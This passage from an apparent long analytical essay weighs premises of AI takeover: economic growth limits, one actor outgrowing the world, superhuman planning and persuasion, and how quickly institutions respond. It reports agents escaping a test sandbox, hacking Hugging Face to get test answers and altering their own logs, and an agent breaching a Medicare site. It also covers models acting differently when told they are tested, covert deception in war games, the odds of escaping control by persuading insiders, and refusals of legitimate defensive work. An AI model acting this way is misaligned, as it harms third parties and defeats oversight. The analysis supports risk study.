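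Much flimsier panels, designed to last only a year, might generate as much energy as it took to make them in about ten days, but they rely on materials that nobody yet uses at scale. Even with such panels, Binder finds that power production could not double faster than about every ten days to a month, after allowing for factories and delivery times. Complicated products such as chips and robots would probably take longer.

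Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first. But building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to continue that growth would badly damage the climate.

Metals are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost slows growth very little, and aluminum can replace scarce copper in most wiring. Land would eventually run out. In Binder's calculation, covering all of it with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, more than 300 times what the world uses now, which allows about eight doublings of energy use. People would object long before the eighth doubling because the panels would cover their farms and cities.

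Current electricity supply is a much nearer limit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected that amount to more than double by 2030. If an eight-chip server draws 12 kilowatts, the chips that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI would need about 1.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of one very large nuclear reactor. A developer can't simply buy this much power, because it often takes years to get new power lines and gas turbines.

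### Chips and robots

Advanced chips may be the hardest product to make at a faster rate. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and it ships only about 50 of its most advanced type a year. Each machine contains parts from many specialized suppliers. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and bring into full production.

A reader of Binder's first article suggested that chips could therefore delay the whole process, perhaps after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spend far more on them without slowing much. But his tables show what chips cost, and spending more doesn't always get them made sooner. He also assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. That assumption rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and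 the plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that in 2025 manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months, but the trend may not last because it started from such a small base. Robotic arms are a much older industry, and their output was doubling only every eight years.

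Reaching production of ten million humanoid robots a year would take a little over nine doublings, or less than five years at the recent pace. Epoch AI also examined how much wars have accelerated production, including American mobilization in the Second World War and drone-making after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, growth sped up 1.4 to 2.2 times. A similar speedup would cut the doubling time for established kinds of robot to 10 to 16 months. If humanoid production doubled only that fast, it would take eight to twelve years to reach ten million a year.

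Epoch AI assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. AI systems might do it faster, particularly if they could find new suppliers and solve problems on the production line. They would still need factory buildings, which usually take one to two years to put up, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

### The economists' dispute

In models like Jones's, growth in rich countries gradually slows if the number of researchers stops rising. Over the longer run, world growth sped up before it slowed. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists rough doubling times for world output, which fell from about 1,000 years in the first millennium to 40 years by 1900 and 15 years by 1975, then rose to 20 years or more. A common explanation is that extra food once supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more food. The loop weakened when richer families began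 to have fewer children.

In a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI could make economic growth accelerate again. Output depends on ideas, equipment and workers. More investment doesn't increase the number of people, but it could increase the number of AI workers. If equipment and workers both double, output doubles even with the same ideas. If some of the workers also produce new ideas, output more than doubles, so each round of investment brings faster growth than the last.

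Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and consider most unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that if AI can replace most human labor, growth about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30 percent a year, is plausible. They add that nobody should be very confident of it. At that rate, output would double in a little over two and a half years, which is slower than Binder's maximum rates.

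In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. He reasoned that if machines were taking over production, the share of income going to owners of capital should rise quickly, along with investment in computers and software. Most of his tests found no such pattern, and the few that found trends in that direction suggested the acceleration was still about a century away. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows twelve indicators each month and also reports "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

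These tests could detect an acceleration that is under way, but they provide little evidence about one that depends on machines nobody has built yet. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only about 1 percent to American output over ten years has the same limitation. Binder objects that Acemoglu practically assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level. Binder's own calculation instead assumes that AI can do all human work, which sceptics doubt. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he made the fair criticism that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

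Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. When a product becomes abundant, its price falls, so economists give it less weight in total output. If robots made a thousand times as many cars while the number of haircuts stayed the same, haircuts might become most of the economy, and measured growth would look modest. For a military that wanted drones, the number of factories would matter more than measured growth.

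### From 1 percent of the world to half

Suppose an actor (a company, a country or a system) produces a share s of world output and doubles its production every D years, while everyone else grows 3 percent a year. The time it needs to produce as much as everyone else together is

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (ln 2/D − ln 1.03)

| Doubling time | Years to half of world output, starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% |
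|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 14 |
| 2 years | 14 | 29 |
| 5 years | 42 | 84 |

One percent of world output is about what the Netherlands produces, and 0.01 percent is about $12 billion a year. The doubling time matters more than the starting share. Starting with a hundredth as much only doubles the wait, while lengthening the doubling time from one year to five makes the wait six times as long.

The calculation assumes that nobody copies the leader. If everyone else began doubling every year after a delay of three years, an actor that started with 1 percent of world output would reach about 7 percent and stay there. A country that started with 25 percent, roughly the American share, would pass half with a lead of only two years, because its production would quadruple in that time. Binder also gives the example of a two-year lead.

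### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth keeps accelerating and larger economies grow faster. Its equation has the same form as Ord's example of accelerating growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size increases growth. If one country starts twice as large as another, the smaller one has only doubled its output by the time the larger one's heads toward infinity. A moderate lead could therefore become enormous before physical limits ended the acceleration.

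Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and stopped trading, the other 75 percent could outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading and still outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would put the United States at about 70 percent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

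No country makes everything it needs, especially chips, so cutting off trade would greatly reduce its output. Forethought argues that a country whose economy doubled every year could soon recover from even a threefold drop. It might also separate from its trading partners gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to get better terms.

A country that leads in AI might not outgrow the rest, because other countries could copy its technology. Forethought finds this objection the most convincing. Other countries could steal files, take apart robots, or train their models on the answers of the leader's models. The leader's own companies would also help them by competing to sell abroad. If American AI designed a robot factory for a German manufacturer, the factory and its robots would be in Germany. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to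 keep its technology from spreading, which would mean stopping its companies from making very profitable sales.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected countries to copy each other's technology more slowly. If AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human employee would know enough to leak it and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small country with a head start of perhaps months could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This secrecy would protect designs better than products, since a buyer could still take a robot apart to see how it works.

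Members of a winning group might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought considers this less of an obstacle for a single country, because its government could stop such a split.

A country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. It could then stay ahead even after others had copied its technology. Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the solar system or only 60 percent.

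A single company would have a much harder task. Forethought imagines one that briefly controls all the leading AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else within nine months, the company would have to double its equipment every month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought originally thought growth that fast was unlikely immediately after AI matched human abilities. In a later note, it said the scenario was more plausible if the company's AI had first gone through an intelligence explosion in software. At Binder's fastest rate with present technology, the company would double its equipment only once in those nine months.

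## Planning, forecasting and persuasion

The seventh premise is that greater intelligence brings much better planning, forecasting and persuasion. This premise matters most for a system that starts with few resources of its own. A company that can't build factories fast enough, for example, might still achieve its goals if it plans better than its rivals, anticipates events, or persuades other people to use their factories for its purposes.

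### The argument from chess

Yudkowsky and others often defend the claim that a superintelligent system could out-plan humanity with an argument about chess. An ordinary player can't predict every move of a far stronger player, because that would require playing just as well, but can confidently predict who will win. By the same reasoning, people should expect to lose to a superintelligent system even though they can't say how it would defeat them.

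In chess, decades of games support this prediction. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 but won only one of six games in the rematch a year later, according to *The Human Checkmate* in The New Atlantis. The best programs are now probably about 800 rating points above the human champion. Since every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, a player with that advantage can expect about 0.99 points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. There is no comparable rating for skill at running a war or a government.

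A chess program can beat a rival that calculates faster. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Doubting the AI Mystics* (2019), Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games in 2017 against Stockfish 8, then one of the best chess programs. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some of AlphaZero's best moves baffled human experts.

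Four features of chess make the prediction safe, and real conflicts have each of them to a much smaller degree.

1. **Fixed rules.** Neither player can add a piece or cut off the other's electricity. In a real conflict people can do both, but a clever system might also find moves that nobody else knew were possible. Hackers already make a living this way.
2. **Full information.** Both players see the whole board. A general doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are, and thinking harder won't always reveal them.
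3. **Equal forces.** Great skill can make up for a real handicap. An adapted version of the chess program Leela can start without a knight and still beat grandmasters in fast games. But a player who has only a king left can't win at all, however well he plays.
4. **Endless practice.** AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself before it met Stockfish. Nobody can fight the same war twice, and a simulated war is only as good as its designers' knowledge of real ones.

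The chess argument is a good answer to people who feel safe because they can't think of a way for an AI system to beat them. Failing to imagine a winning plan is poor evidence that none exists, though it isn't evidence that there is one either. In some positions, no winning plan exists.

### Go, poker and Diplomacy

Go is like chess, and unlike some other games, in that both players see everything, and programs have been just as dominant there. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and then beat that version by 100 games to none (Mind Matters, 2021).

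Even in Go, the stronger player doesn't always win. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could normally beat any human. He slowly encircled a group of the program's stones, which it didn't defend until too late. Researchers had found this trick by having another program search for weaknesses, and they could play as many games as they needed to find one. People might not get many chances to look for weaknesses in a superintelligent system, which would also be looking for weaknesses in them.

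Poker adds hidden information. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. Her opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If she is bluffing exactly one third of the time, he gains nothing on average whether he calls or folds. Even if he knows her strategy perfectly, he can't profit from it, because he doesn't know which bets are bluffs. A weaker player who randomizes well can therefore limit how much a cleverer opponent gains from prediction.

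Programs have become better than people at poker. In 2017 Libratus, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. It won an average of about 15 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per 100 hands. But luck typically moves the result of 100 hands by about 150 big blinds in either direction, so a professional would have finished ahead in about 46 of every 100 sessions of that length. Libratus needed thousands of hands to make its advantage reliable, and a system trying to take over a country might get only one attempt.

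In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Programs reached superhuman play in a two-player version without negotiation. But in the seven-player game, also without negotiation, a program that had learned only by playing itself developed a style that didn't fit with humanlike players. Nobody wins this game without some help from the others, so calculating well isn't enough if the others play differently than the program expects.

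Meta's program Cicero learned to play Diplomacy, the game that most resembles politics, from human games and messages. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than once. This was a remarkable result, but the lead was much smaller than in games where programs have won 100 to none. A language model built today would probably negotiate better than Cicero did.

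### How far ahead anyone can see

Planning usually requires some idea of what will happen next. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits this kind of foresight for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every T days, a forecast stays useful for

t = T × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that the forecaster can accept. Data a thousand times more precise makes e a thousand times smaller, which adds only log₂ 1,000, or about ten, doublings. If errors double every two days, that is 20 extra days. A millionfold improvement would add 40.

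In Heninger's pinball example, each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position about fivefold, so twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An error the size of an atom grows to more than two centimeters, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next. A thousandfold better measurement would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure an atom, so intelligence can't extend the forecast indefinitely.

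Weather is the best-known chaotic system. Computer forecasts of the next few days have improved steadily, but Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess from past climate records. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behavior impossible to predict, which could make people harder to manipulate.

Chaos still leaves room for useful prediction. It is often possible to predict averages, as climate scientists do, even when individual events are unpredictable. Similarly, a fundraiser doesn't have to know what each donor will say, only which appeal raises more money. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed.

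Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that planners can deal with an uncertain future without predicting it precisely. An expert pinball player can't predict twelve bounces ahead, but keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. People can't forecast next month's weather, so they build houses that stand up to any of it. A superintelligent planner could likewise choose plans that work in most possible futures and correct them as it goes.

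How well a plan stays on track depends on how often the planner can correct it. If errors double every week, a planner that corrects course every four weeks lets them grow sixteenfold between corrections, while one that does so daily lets them grow only about 10 percent. A fast system could therefore keep a plan on track much better than a slow organization, even if it could see no further ahead.

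Sensitivity to small changes can also be useful. In the early 1980s, NASA sent a spacecraft with little remaining fuel on a long journey to a comet. Its engineers used small, carefully timed thrusts and several passes near the Moon, whose gravity provided most of the change in course. An AI system that understood a political crisis as well as the engineers understood the spacecraft's motion might change the outcome of the crisis with a few messages.

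Unlike a spacecraft, a system planning against people has opponents. One commenter pointed out that people who are closer to events and can react quickly may undo a cleverer planner's work, especially if they make some choices at random. A system that acts from a distance also has to keep checking the results, because errors start growing again when it loses contact. A system in hiding would therefore have to choose between controlling its plan and staying hidden.

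### Whether greater skill pays over years

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think superhuman skill gives less of an advantage the further ahead one plans. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they compare a company that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, because someone can test a bridge design or a piece of software soon after it is finished. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

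Barak and Edelman conclude that long-term leadership doesn't depend mainly on processing information quickly. They argue that sophisticated models beat simple ones over short periods, but that over long enough periods both do no better than a rule of thumb. They also point out that, in the Swedish data discussed earlier, doctors scored higher than the chief executives of large companies but earned only a third as much.

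Such data tell us little about minds far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman add that companies would probably already hire cleverer executives if that helped. But companies have only had humans to choose from, so their hiring choices don't show whether superhuman intelligence would help.

A long-term advantage can also come from many short-term ones. If a system makes each of 100 successive decisions 1 percent better than its rival does, and the gains compound, it ends up 2.7 times ahead without looking far into the future. Barak and Edelman could reply that the human chief executive would have AI help with each of those decisions too, since they think the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and people who use AI systems for short-term tasks.

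This reply depends on people keeping up with their advisers. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the people no longer added anything. A company that waits for a person to approve every step might likewise find that the person adds nothing. It would still have some protection, because checking a proposal is usually easier than thinking of it.

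Barak and Edelman also expected long-term planning to be difficult to train. If every step of a task carries a 5 percent risk of ruining it, about 60 percent of attempts get through ten steps but only 0.6 percent get through a hundred. A system that learns only from successful attempts would have very little to learn from on long tasks. It can return to an earlier position in chess and try again, but it usually can't do the same when running a business.

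Developers have made more progress on this problem than the essay might suggest. The time horizons METR measures have reached 16 hours, and Claude agents worked on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days. However, computers could check most of the agents' work as they went. Barak and Edelman count even a whole piece of software as a short-term goal, and reserve "long-term" for plans such as a company's strategy for the next decade. Nobody has yet had time to test a current system on a plan that long.

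### Forecasting world events

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They thought skilled people were already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

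Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability given to an event and the result, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and 0.101 for the best language model. This is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a 72 percent chance every time and giving it 68 percent. The institute estimated from the models' rate of improvement that they would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

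AI forecasting has advanced faster in public contests. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular tournament, the Metaculus Cup, on politics, economics and other current events. In the summer of 2025 a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants, and in 2026 an AI system won.

That victory doesn't quite meet the terms of the prediction, because the questions are not all geopolitical and most of the human entrants work alone. Luck also affects the ranking. If two forecasters' scores typically differ by about 0.1 on a question, it takes about 400 questions to reliably detect an average difference of 0.01. The 2025 summer contest had about 60, enough to detect a difference of about 0.025. With so many entrants, the winner of one season is probably both very good and somewhat lucky. The improvement from eighth place to first is better evidence than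 the win alone.

Metaculus has also compared AI systems with a team of professional forecasters, which is closer to the test Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals were still clearly ahead of the best systems. In a fair test today, such a team would have its own AI tools and answer several hundred geopolitical questions. Until someone runs that test, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is in doubt but not refuted.

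Even if AI clearly beat the best human forecasters, that might not bring much power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the best people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, a system could win every contest but only by a small margin. A small margin is valuable to someone who makes thousands of bets, such as an insurer or a trader, but much less so to a government deciding once whether to start a war. A system that could produce good forecasts on thousands of narrow questions within minutes might help that government more than one that was slightly more accurate on a few important questions.

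### Persuading debaters' audiences and donors

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion. They wrote that anyone who has tried to get a dog to give up a bone knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. But people, unlike dogs, can follow an argument.

The best experimental evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

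| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from an earlier persuasion contest | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
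| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that almost half of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. They found no individual human persuader who was reliably better than the AI systems. Large bonuses, including a top prize of £1,000, gave the human persuaders good reason to try hard.

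The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The systems seem to have won by presenting more facts, or what looked like facts. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

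At equal speed, current systems were only about as good as expert persuaders, which counts against the idea that they understand people better. Speed is still a real advantage, and developers can combine it with copying, so that one model holds a million such conversations at once. A superintelligent system might also have better insight into people, but these experiments don't test that.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI system increased it by 21 pence.

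Neither experiment tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing their minds about a policy in a survey does people no harm. The donors did give up money, but only a small amount, and many people are glad to have helped a charity, so it is hard to say that they acted against their own interest. A proper test would compare AI systems with skilled fraudsters at getting people to do something seriously harmful to themselves, and no ethics committee is likely to approve that. The experiments do show that human persuaders were further from the limit of persuasion in general than one might have thought.

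Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An effect of two points could still decide a close election if enough voters had such a conversation, but most voters wouldn't agree to a 14-minute political discussion with a stranger, and the other side could also use AI.

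A system trying to escape human control would only have to persuade one person with the right access, not shift average opinion, and it could try many people. But some of them would report it. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding and a 1 in 20 chance of being reported, the system would have only about a 2 percent chance of succeeding before someone reported it. It would have to become about fifty times as persuasive, or choose its targets very carefully, to make the odds roughly even.

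### Language models in simulated wars

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also tested planning, forecasting and deception together by running 21 crisis games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match the announced intention.

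Some of the play was skillful. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict approached nuclear war, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted. Claude won all six of the games it played against other models without a deadline.

When a scenario had a deadline, Claude won only two games out of six, while GPT-5.2 won six out of eight after winning none of its four open-ended games. GPT-5.2 had been so restrained in the open-ended games that other models took advantage of it, but it became far more aggressive when a deadline made defeat certain. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

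Claude's forecasts were usually good, with an average error of 85 points on a scale of actions that ran up to 1,000. They failed when the opponent's incentives changed, so that its past behavior was no longer a guide. Human leaders make this mistake too. The mistake would be especially serious for a planner that wants to overthrow the existing order, because its opponents would be in a situation they had never faced before.

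These simulations reveal the models' habits better than they measure any advantage over people. Payne's had no human players, so it can't show whether the models planned better or worse than a government would. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change, and twelve games is a small sample for GPT-5.2. The models chose from a fixed list of actions and had nothing real to lose. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which is unlike how any government has behaved in a nuclear crisis.

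*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) allows a more direct comparison, because it gives several models the same briefings and choices that people had in multi-round crisis exercises. But it measures whether models make the same choices as people, not whether they make better ones. An exercise has no agreed right answer, and only its designer can say how a choice would have turned out.

A model's choices can also depend on whether it has been told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost and the likely civilian and military deaths. The average answer was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to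 7.3, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models before he added the sentence, and civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 of them afterwards.

Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, since the experiment can't reveal their intentions. But if one sentence can change both a model's answer and the considerations behind it, the model's behavior in a simulated war is an unreliable guide to its behavior in a real one.

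## How fast human institutions can respond

A superintelligent system's plan, however good, would fail if people stopped it early enough. The eighth premise is that companies, courts, regulators and armies would not stop the system, because they would notice too late or fail to act.

A response has four steps. People have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The response comes in time if

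noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time to the point of no return

The point of no return, after which people can't undo what the system has done, may come long after the system's first move. For example, someone who steals a password gains little if the owner changes it the next morning, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Speeding up one step of a process helps only if that step was taking much of the total time, as in Amdahl's law.

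### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the test answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving each other messages on an internal software server, and an OpenAI team sees some of this |
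| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to the hacking test but decide they needn't stop it |
| July 5 | After the server crashes, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which ends the attack |
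| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack; it stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI owned the computers running the agents and had an alert two weeks before the attack, but it made the connection only a week after the attack ended.

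OpenAI's monitoring tool worked in June, and staff quickly found out where the activity came from, but they misjudged how much it mattered. A faster alarm would not have helped much, because even in early July the managers responsible for security incidents didn't realize that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that was important.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to detect the attack from warning signs in routine security data. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. At one minute per event, a person would have needed about seven working weeks to go through the log.

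The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Forlini also reports that most of the agents' actions failed. This did little to help the defenders, because the agents could try another approach almost immediately.

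People outside the two companies waited much longer for an explanation, because OpenAI did not publish its full report until August 26, six weeks after the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A government that wanted to act in July would have had to rely mostly on what the companies told it.

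### The Medicare breach

About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the blocks on an Australian government website of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It obtained non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

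| Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|
| The agent gains access (June 18, or June 19 in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI has found the breach in a review of past activity (by August 12) | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare (September 10) | 84 |
| Agency staff see the email | 85 |
| The agency confirms the security flaw | 89 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
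| Australia announces the breach (September 24) | 98 |

The government's own systems never detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often receives hoaxes, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours.

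Eighty-four of the 93 days passed before OpenAI emailed the agency, so even a perfectly efficient agency would have saved only nine. OpenAI had known about the incident for about a month by then. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company puts incidents affecting other organizations on its "Slow Track" for publication. Albanese said that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had admitted the company's procedures weren't good enough.

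These two cases could make institutions look slower or faster than they really are. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the July tests, and it later found that the review system in its products would have flagged many of the agents' actions. A better prepared company would have noticed sooner. But the agents weren't trying to take over anything, and although they tried to alter records of their own activity, as Chan and colleagues note, they also crashed a server and set off alarms. A system that put more effort into hiding could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

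### Pauses, delays and new rules

Companies have acted quickly on problems they considered serious. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On September 25 the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. A few hours later it paused training of its newest models, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, and said it expected to need more pauses.

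The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* instead links this pause to a September incident, in which a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. A second AI model monitoring the training caught it. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, and has since built a system that can stop a research model within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Stopping a model then takes almost no time, so almost all of the delay comes from noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding to act.

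OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Releases soon resumed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. A week later, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt.

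On November 30, Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, a difference that UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and competitors. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

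These decisions show that a leading developer can stop its own work within hours and, as in Anthropic's case, may do so without waiting for an accident. But the pauses were short and voluntary, so they didn't test whether a company would stop for a year while a rival carried on, or whether a government would force it to stop.

Governments have mostly moved more slowly. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Amodei wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new round of training, let regulators ban a release, and place independent assessors inside AI companies. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, so some outside oversight can begin before any such law passes.

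When AI progress speeds up, the same delay also leaves institutions further behind. UNN reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If so, during a year spent writing and passing a law, the models will improve as much as they would have in nearly two years at the old pace.

### Software patches and vaccines

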